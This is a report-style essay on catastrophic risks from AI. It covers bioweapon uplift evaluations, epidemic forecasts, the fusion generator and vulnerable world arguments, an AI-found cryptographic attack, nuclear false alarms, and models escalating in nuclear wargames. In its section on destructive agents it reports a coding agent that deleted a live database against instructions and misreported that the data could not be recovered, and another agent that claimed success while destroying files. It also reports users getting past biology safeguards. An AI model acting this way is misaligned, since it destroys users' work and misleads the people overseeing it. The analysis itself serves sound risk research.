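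A policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) distinguishes lone attackers from states. Denying information and materials may block a lone attacker, but a state can mostly get both, so other countries have to deter it from using the weapon. A state programme also has trained staff and laboratories, so experiments on novices are a poor guide to how much AI would help it. It might gain little from basic instructions but a lot from a system that could do the work of scarce specialists.

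Scientists disagree about how worried to be, and MIT Technology Review reports that quite a few consider the existing measures sufficient. That view is harder to defend when the user already works in a laboratory than when the user is a novice, and it is harder to defend for models that come after those of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because it doesn't cover AI connected to tools that automate laboratory work.

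### What one developer concludes about its models

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A "CB-2" model could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help attackers with ample resources.

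Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. The two conclusions may rest on slightly different tests, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists a change to the threshold for new weapons.

In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes from Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, another recent model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small changes to existing work. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would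 have changed it.

MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and noted that the assessment depends on tests that take a lot of human labour. With new versions in June, September and November, there is little time to run such tests well.

The laboratory trial, in which chatbots did not raise the completion rate, may have reached a different result from the CB-1 verdict because it used models more than a year older and participants with less training than many people with "a basic technical background". A company deciding on safeguards before a release also has good reason to assume that its model is dangerous when the evidence is mixed. Capability tests don't measure the probability of an attack. They show what a model could contribute if someone wanted the weapon, had the materials and got past the safeguards. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines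 how far such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk.

The safeguards are partly meant to sort users by purpose. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, is open to everyone, while biomedical organisations can apply for the more permissive Mythos. But a user's purpose is hard to determine. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used its models for work that could help develop biological weapons. Tabarrok notes that these included virus research with military links and plans to work on pathogens with greater pandemic potential. Some of the users got around access controls and hid sensitive parts of their research, but outsiders don't know whether they meant to build a weapon.

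Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objects that the company blocked these users without being legally required to. Tabarrok asks what will happen with models that no large company controls. Safeguards on one product do less to stop an attacker who can use another. They can also fail on the product itself. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the chatbots despite the safeguards.

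### How AI changes the chance of an epidemic

Researchers have asked people to forecast how AI capabilities affect the probability of disaster. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again, assuming AI had reached certain capabilities.

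| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and checks on DNA orders | 0.4% |

Over ten years, a constant risk of 0.3 per cent a year would mean about a 3 per cent chance of at least one such epidemic, and 1.5 per cent a year would mean about a 14 per cent chance.

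Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked a similar question later in 2025, after o3 had passed the test. The median answer was again 0.3 per cent, so the 1.5 per cent estimate should not be read as the current risk. The panels and definitions differed slightly, but forecasters seem to worry less about a good test score once they have seen it than when they were asked to imagine it.

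Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) in connection with the laboratory trial. Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected chatbots to raise the completion rate from 12 to 27 per cent. The virologists overestimated both rates the most. After learning that chatbots had made no significant difference, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

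So a surprising result in the best available experiment moved the forecast by a tenth of a percentage point. Respondents may have thought novices with chatbots were only a small part of the risk. When asked to imagine a future trial in which chatbots raised the completion rate fivefold, from 5 to 25 per cent, they gave a median risk of 0.7 per cent, about double their previous answer. On these answers, laboratory skill matters, but the risk rises much less than in proportion to it, as one would expect if other steps were still holding attackers back.

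Respondents also disagreed widely, which the median does not show. In the first survey, a quarter put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, a difference of at least two hundredfold. The reported medians are better evidence of whether informed people think AI raises or lowers the risk than of how large the risk is.

None of these figures covers attacks alone. Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases as human-caused, so a laboratory leak by well-meaning researchers would count. By contrast, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models only epidemics caused by a lone attacker. It uses historical cases and expert judgement to convert test results into an annual probability. This is closer to measuring misuse, but it leaves out states and organised groups.

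The threshold of 100,000 deaths is also far below the end of civilisation. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) uses a much higher threshold, a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity with AI as its "proximate cause". Four leading AI models forecast a median chance of 6 per cent that this would happen by 2050, while human experts who answered a similar question gave 2 per cent. Neither number is an estimate of the risk from AI-assisted weapons, because both cover other routes to catastrophe as well, and a forecaster might reasonably exclude a case in which a person released a pathogen that an AI had helped to make, on the grounds that the person was the proximate cause.

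### Whether the danger is people and not AI

Critics of talk about existential risk often say that people are the real danger. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty and reconstruct it from remarks in the media. "Frailty" here includes ignorance, bias and recklessness as well as malice. In a slightly shortened form, the argument runs:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
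2. If so, we can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant kinds of frailty.
3. We have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. If all this is true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios such as a takeover by superintelligent AI.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the first premise holds for every risk, because researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still together produce something dangerous. A defender of the premise could call the researchers' lack of coordination a frailty too. But by that reasoning every harm from technology can be traced back to frailty, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

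For weapons, the first premise is true, because an attack requires a hostile person, but that doesn't make the person the best place to intervene. In the worked example, withdrawing the chatbot's help would undo the whole tenfold increase in expected attacks. Achieving the same by changing people's minds would require dissuading 18 of the 20 seekers. These numbers are invented, but the forecasts support the same conclusion. Experts thought that safeguards on AI and checks on DNA orders, which don't make anyone less hostile, would together cut the annual risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent.

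Efforts to reduce malice also have limits. Swoboda and colleagues question whether humanity can overcome its frailties well enough to manage the risk. If one person or a small group could use the weapon, a reform that reached nearly everybody might still miss the people who would use it.

The critics could accept all of this and say that restricting dangerous AI is a way of dealing with human frailty. I think that is right, and it makes the slogan "people are the danger" a much weaker objection. The slogan then becomes a reason to test models for biological uplift, screen their users and regulate their release, which is most of what those worried about misuse are asking for.

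Their last premise is more useful as a warning than as an argument. Swoboda and colleagues reply that society can work on misuse and takeover at the same time, and that finding out which weaknesses matter may require studying the worst scenarios. But the critics are right that the two dangers need separate evidence. Helping a novice grow cells doesn't show that a chatbot tends to seek power, so someone can consistently find the biological results alarming and still think an AI takeover is far-fetched.

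## Dangerous technology that nobody asked for as a weapon

A dangerous technology could be created without anyone intending harm, if someone asks an AI for cheap electricity and the AI does as it is told. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth described such a case in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020). Readers raised several objections, and some questioned whether the AI matters to the story at all.

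### The fusion generator

Wentworth imagines asking "GPT-N", a future successor to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, to design a fusion generator simple enough to build in a garage. He builds the generator from GPT-N's design, finds that it works exactly as described, and puts the plans online. Soon the world has cheap, clean power.

He never asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. If he had, GPT-N would have answered that it could, but nothing prompted it to mention this. Once the design is in wide use, people eventually work this out, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

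Until that last step, nobody intends any harm. The user wants electricity, and GPT-N, if it intends anything, intends to answer the request. But a person who later builds a warhead to destroy a city does intend the deaths, so the scenario removes harmful intent only from the AI and the inventor. To remove it completely, we could suppose that a badly built generator might explode by accident and destroy a city.

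The mistake can't be undone once the plans are published. Some people had suggested making AI safer by allowing it only reversible actions. Wentworth objects that shared information can't be taken back, and that an AI unable to share information could do very little. Withdrawing the chatbot's help in the worked example would bring the risk back down, but withdrawing GPT-N after the plans were online would achieve nothing.

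The user also doesn't know what to ask. Wentworth compares AI to a table saw, which is safe only if the operator uses it safely. Most people can see how a saw might hurt them, but powerful AI is valuable mainly for problems too complicated for people to reason about, where the dangers are also hard to see. He would rather have designers build in protection once, as they do with saws that stop when the blade touches skin, than rely on users to get it right every time.

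Suppose the chance that some user makes a disastrous oversight is 1 per cent each year, an invented figure. The chance of at least one over a century is then 63 per cent. A reader replied that accident rates usually fall as people learn. If the 1 per cent shrank by a tenth every year, the total chance would stay below 10 per cent however long people used the technology. This reply works for ordinary accidents, but people learn from accidents partly by having them, and in this scenario one oversight is enough to cause the disaster.

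Several safeguards against attackers would also fail here. A developer who screened users by purpose would approve this user, and suppliers couldn't spot suspicious orders if every household were buying the same parts. Wentworth thinks restricting access to GPT-N is necessary but not sufficient, because even a small group of well-meaning users could forget to ask about bombs.

Another reader objected that building a weapon takes more than a design. A truck driver built a replica of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources, but apparently without the uranium core, so it was not a weapon. The objection is strong for known nuclear weapons. The scenario avoids it by assuming a generator that people can build from materials they can get, and nobody knows whether such a generator is possible. The scenario is therefore more useful as an account of how a hidden danger could spread than as a forecast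 about fusion.

### Whether a warning would have helped

The user could have asked GPT-N about the danger. GPT-N answers truthfully in the scenario, so even a general question about whether to publish the plans might have revealed it, and a developer could make the system run such a check on every design. Anyone who makes this reply concedes that a peaceful purpose does not make a request safe, and has to assume that the user can trust the answer.

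Wentworth discusses that problem in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone in what looks like a strange ritual. An AI could tell the lord that the powder will explode, but he lacks the knowledge to check this, and testing it would mean mixing explosives on the advice of a machine he may not trust. If another AI told him that the ritual let people see distant places, he couldn't tell which AI was right, even after hearing them argue. Wentworth concedes that an AI already known to be aligned could tell people what to look for.

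If the lord can't judge the reply, thinking of the right question would not have saved him. But he can benefit from a warning without verifying it, because he loses little by standing well back. A rule to delay publication after any plausible warning would have stopped the fusion plans, as long as false alarms were rare enough for people to keep obeying it.

Others argued that an AI that was really trying to help would volunteer the warning, because it would infer that the user did not want home fusion if it also made home-made warheads possible. In one reader's more cautious version, the AI also has to keep talking with the user until it is confident that they understand the implications of the request.

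A system that only imitates human writing might be particularly bad at this. Suppose that 99 of every 100 people who invent the generator notice the danger and keep quiet. The published designs then all come from people who missed it, and a system trained to continue such texts would miss it too. (Developers now train chatbots to be helpful as well as to predict text, which makes the problem less severe.)

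The proposal requires more than an obedient tool. To volunteer the right warnings, the AI needs its own model of what people want, and Wentworth agrees that this becomes more important as AI handles more complex problems. But the reader who suggested checking the user's understanding also warned that systems that learn human values might pursue a flawed approximation of them, resist correction or manipulate people. An AI with protective aims would be less likely to overlook the bomb, but it would carry these risks.

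### Whether the AI is essential

A human inventor could spend years designing the same generator, overlook the same danger and publish the same plans. When a reader made this point, Wentworth more or less agreed. His own historical example, leaded petrol, did not involve AI. It made engines run more smoothly, but its harm took decades of large-scale use to appear, so laboratory tests could not reveal it.

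So the danger in this scenario isn't specific to AI. One reader saw it as a story about the spread of dangerous technology, which could end badly even if AI systems always did what their users wanted. Another pointed out that nothing is inherently safe, and that anyone who argues for worrying about such tools has to show that the harm is reasonably likely. Both points seem right to the extent that the scenario doesn't include an estimate of how likely the harm is.

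AI could still change that probability by giving people inventions they don't understand. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, understood what it could lead to and tried to persuade colleagues not to publish. Someone who receives a finished design from an AI may know too little physics to have that worry. Wentworth answers the objection by arguing that the ability to notice subtle problems has to grow along with the ability to design things. AI would make the situation better or worse depending on whether checking or design improved faster.

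### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) also starts from Szilard's case, and compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Suppose instead that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to build one. Szilard could not have warned other physicists effectively without telling them why, and that would have spread the secret. Even if he had kept quiet, other scientists would have discovered it too.

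The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what nearly everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is a catastrophe as this report uses the term, but not necessarily an existential one.

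Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of vulnerability, two of which are relevant to the fusion generator. In a "Type-1" vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it cause devastation. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the penalty. In a world of 8 billion people, that is over 8,000. If only one in twenty of them succeeded, they would destroy 400 cities.

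The fusion generator would create this kind of vulnerability. The final attacks require harmful intent, but it is common enough that we can almost assume it once the technology has spread. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people with such intent might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because some technologies would be so destructive that a handful of users could cause a catastrophe.

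In a "Type-0" vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who use it devastate civilisation without intending to. Bostrom also requires that they would have used it even if they had coordinated well, which excludes disasters caused by competitive pressure.

A smaller accident shows how experts can miss such a risk. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Before the first nuclear test, scientists had also calculated, correctly, that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If the atmosphere had been flammable in this way and they had made an error like the one at Castle Bravo, the test would have killed everyone without anyone intending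 it.

Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson, replying in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), doubted a related claim, that small groups can do more and more damage, because he had seen no data series showing such a trend. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles score about the same per dollar on an index of lethality. This is evidence against a steady trend, but it is only weak evidence about whether a single discovery could break the pattern. Hanson also worried that extreme, unlikely scenarios are a poor basis for policy, since one can imagine equally extreme dangers from the stronger government that Bostrom's remedies require.

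### Whether faster discovery is more dangerous

If the urn does contain a black ball, an AI that speeds up research could lead someone to draw it sooner. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, call this the argument from catastrophic tools. The argument is that some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if people developed them, and AI will greatly speed up their development and widen access to them, so AI poses an existential risk. Wider access matters mostly because of hostile users, but faster development can be dangerous even without them. One version of the argument in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* concerns only accidents, which become more likely as powerful technologies become more common.

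Grace and Young list two counterarguments. Developing a catastrophic technology may not make its use likely, and technologies capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. Nuclear weapons give some support to the first, since no country has used one in war since 1945. But only nine states have them, and restraint is much less likely to hold if thousands of people can each decide whether to use a technology.

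AI Impacts adds that AI should also speed up work on defences. That may not be enough if the defences need work that AI cannot speed up. Suppose a dangerous technology is 30 years of research away and its remedy 50, which leaves 20 years of exposure. If AI makes all research ten times as fast, the technology arrives after 3 years and the remedy after 5, so the exposure falls to 2 years. But suppose the remedy needs only 10 years of research, followed by 25 years of building and legislation that AI cannot shorten. The exposure is then 5 years without AI, but with AI it grows to 23, because the technology arrives after 3 years and the remedy after 26.

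The premises therefore don't establish that faster discovery raises the total risk. AI Impacts also notes that many technologies accelerate progress and that AI is not clearly worse than the others. The argument is stronger for dangers whose remedies depend on slow physical or political work than for those where defence mostly requires finding the right idea.

### An AI finds a flaw in a signature scheme

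AI research has already removed one proposed defence. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model did not specialise in this kind of cryptography.

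HAWK is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It disguises a highly structured lattice, and an attacker has to work out how the disguised version matches the original. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain kind of lattice symmetry would roughly halve the dimension of the problem. They had not found a symmetry that worked against HAWK, but the model found one.

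The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated work needed to break HAWK-256, a small version published as a target for attackers, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's code is expected to take under four hours on a large server. For HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too much work to be practical.

No harm followed, mainly because nobody was relying on HAWK. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, and the designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Doubling the size of its keys would have restored its security but removed the efficiency that made it attractive. The attack does not extend to the other schemes NIST is considering. NIST had also invited experts to look for this kind of flaw before anyone used the candidates.

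This case differs from the fusion generator because the researchers asked for an attack and knew whom to warn. The result was also easy to check, because the code recovers a working key and signs a message with it. Many discoveries are harder to verify. For example, two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the same model's improved attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher.

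It is less clear how much the AI sped up the discovery. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says only one modest step had been missing. A human reached similar results later that week, so if that person worked independently, the AI brought the discovery forward by days.

That would also limit how much secrecy could help if a model broke a system people already used. Publishing the attack would help criminals until everyone had switched to another system, but keeping it secret would protect users only until somebody else found it. Anthropic asks what researchers should do in such a case and leaves the answer to academia, government and industry.

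## Errors by AI in systems that can cause mass harm

An AI working inside a power grid, hospital computer system or missile warning network could cause a catastrophe by making a mistake, even without an attacker or a dangerous invention. The grid planner made such a mistake when, lacking the maintenance record, it did not predict that the line would fail. Errors in these systems can do damage because people rely on them, whereas nobody was relying on HAWK when an AI found the flaw in it.

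Most mistakes have only small effects. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a mistake can end in an existential catastrophe only if its effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, and recovery then fails too. The planner that burned out one line would need control of many lines, and its error would have to reach them before anyone stopped it. Suppose a faulty setting reaches another substation every two seconds, and operators take ten minutes to notice and intervene. By then, 300 substations have the faulty setting. If the software had to wait a minute before updating each substation, only 10 would have it.

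Each of these transitions needs its own evidence, so proof that AI systems make errors shows only that the chain can start. People can break the chain without making the AI more accurate, by keeping it away from dangerous equipment, slowing it down or preparing for recovery. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank mistakes below misuse and misalignment as a source of severe harm, but sociologists have debated since the 1980s whether good management can reliably stop such chains.

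### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems, such as nuclear power stations, have both *complex interactions* and *tight coupling*. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. Coupling is tight when each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone understands it. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, since a problem in one department rarely stops the others.

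Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which no individual fault was remarkable. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. An indicator light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They misread other instruments as showing too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

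Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, not because they are frequent. He doubted that extra safety devices would prevent them, because each device adds new interactions. He also thought these systems were hard to manage, because operators need freedom to improvise when interactions are complex and strict central procedures when coupling is tight, and an organisation can't easily provide both.

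Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, thought some organisations did have both. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover land jets on a moving deck and rarely have serious accidents. They attributed these organisations' safety to constant training, overlapping checks and leaders who put safety first. Decisions followed rank in quiet periods, but during flight operations even a junior sailor could call off a landing.

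The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, since no American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. But Sagan found a long record of near misses that fitted Perrow's theory better, partly because the military had often explained errors away instead of learning from them. The dispute is difficult to settle, because Perrow's supporters can always say that a safe system has not had its accident yet, and his opponents can always say that an organisation which had an accident was never highly reliable.

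AI could push a system towards the conditions Perrow described. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI makes already opaque systems more complex, and may shorten response times and make failures harder to address. The Berkeley findings are also less encouraging for AI than they first appear, because carrier crews learned how their equipment behaved through years of practice, whereas AI developers now release new models every few months.

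### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) falsely showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live computer.

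The warning spread because the system automatically sent such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, according to a memorandum for the president published by the National Security Archive. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. An airborne command post built for the president to direct forces took off without the president on board.

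People had reason to doubt the warning because tensions with the Soviet Union were low and the radar sites reported no missiles. NORAD took eight minutes to be confident there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the decision not to retaliate took six minutes. Within months, three more malfunctions set off the American warning systems (Kimball, 2019). In a 1980 memo quoted by Time, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the automated parts would produce misleading indications "from time to time", but he saw no chance that anyone would take an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer data.

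The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a much worse moment, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on the night shift when the satellite warning system signalled an American missile launch, followed by four more. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) reports that Petrov later recalled staring for a few seconds at the word "launch" on a red screen.

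Petrov judged the alarm false, mainly because a real American attack would have begun with a barrage rather than five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* reports that the system had mistaken sunlight on cloud tops for missiles, and that Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him for an incomplete logbook.

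Neither incident involved AI, but both show that a machine with no aims can give a false warning of nuclear attack to the people who would have to respond to one. They are weaker evidence of how close the world came to war. Petrov's job was to monitor and report, so other people would also have had to believe the warning before anyone launched a missile. In both cases, people had a few minutes to check the warning against a separate source of evidence.

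The peaceful outcomes are also weak evidence of safety. There were five alarms, counting the three later American malfunctions. If each had carried a 10 per cent chance of starting a war, there would still have been a 59 per cent chance that all five ended peacefully. Five peaceful outcomes rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a chance of war above about 45 per cent per alarm. How people responded is more informative than the count. They checked the warning against other information. An AI that cut the time for checking from eight minutes to one would remove much of that protection, even if it raised no more false alarms than the old computers.

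### The flash crash

Financial markets already move too fast for such checks. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, and recovered most of the loss within the hour. In a joint report that September, the two federal regulators of US markets traced the fall to a nervous market in which an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

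The program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

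The selling program followed a fixed rule and didn't represent outcomes at all, so the crash supports the claim that a simple system can set off large, rapid effects without intending anything. But it doesn't show harm free of human intent, because Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to misleading the market, including on that day, by placing orders while planning to cancel them. Researchers disagree about how much this contributed to the crash. The operator of the futures exchange also disputed the importance of the large sale.

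The market's recovery is the weakest part of the analogy with a catastrophe. Trading can stop for five seconds without hurting anyone, and an exchange can cancel trades, but neither remedy works for an aircraft in flight or a missile that has been launched.

### Agents that destroyed data

AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a computer's command line, have made more ordinary errors. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The software investor Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the agent, had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. In response, Replit separated the databases that its agent uses for development from those that customers depend on.

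An accident with Google's Gemini CLI the same month is closer to a pure mistake. A user, Anuraag Gupta, asked the agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Windows then gave each file the name of the missing folder, so each one overwrote the last. The agent reported that the files were being moved successfully while it was destroying them.

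In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let the company's Kiro agent make changes to a system the previous December. The agent deleted an environment to rebuild it, and one service was down for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to human error, because an engineer had broader permissions than intended. The outage may have been both an AI error and a human error, since an agent's bad choice does little damage unless someone has given it access.

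Nobody reported a harmful aim in these three cases, but a model also attacked a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, and the purpose of that attack needs closer examination. The three cases are good evidence that agents make destructive errors and that people connect agents to important systems. However, the damage did not spread between organisations, and in two of the cases people restored what the agent had deleted. Such incidents could become much more serious if agents also ran the backups.

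### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

An AI could also make Petrov's kind of judgement, or advise the person who makes it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A language model is therefore more likely to shape the assessments and options that leaders see than to make the decision itself. Bad advice in a real crisis would be another kind of error in a tightly coupled system. Several experiments have tested what models advise or do.

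In the best-known wargame study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear-armed state in 21 games against one another or against a copy of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

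At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

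No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of those it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold every time and won 75 per cent of them. Testing it only without time pressure would have been very misleading about its behaviour.

All-out war happened three times in Payne's simulation, but that count overstates how often the models chose it, because two of the wars resulted from simulated accidents. These accidents randomly replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the affected player learned that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 had deliberately chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a campaign of limited nuclear strikes in the other, and the accident rule raised both to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out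 war deliberately.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents, which happened 46 times across the 21 games, could only make things worse. When one caused all-out war, the game ended at once, so neither side could explain or apologise. The post also points out that even the most aggressive model used tactical weapons or worse in at most 11 per cent of its actions. This figure and the 95 per cent of games are both accurate, because a rare choice has many chances to occur in a crisis with many turns.

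The rules also rewarded escalation. In each turn, territory generally moved towards whichever side had taken the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two, so a model that tried to win would learn to escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes games in which two nuclear-armed states set their own aims and wrote their moves freely, instead of choosing from a menu. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. Each version was run only a few times, so the results suggest a cause of escalation but don't establish it.

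Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate in war games because of the texts they were trained on. Published writing on nuclear strategy deals mostly with threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use the weapons. A model trained on this material would have seen little of the caution that officials express in private. Panda and Reddie also argue that these games are evidence about models, not about how people would fight a war. This limits the games' use for studying human crises, but if governments take advice from models, the models' behaviour is part of the risk.

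Jensen and colleagues avoided some of these problems by asking single questions with no game to win. They put 151 expert-written scenarios, in thousands of variations, to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Most of these choices were threats, and models chose actual use in fewer than 2 per cent of answers.

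The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who asked only once could not know that the answer might change. The most consistent model in these scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency does not imply safety. The study has no human answers for comparison, and its multiple-choice format did not offer steps such as asking for more information, which is close to what people did in 1979.

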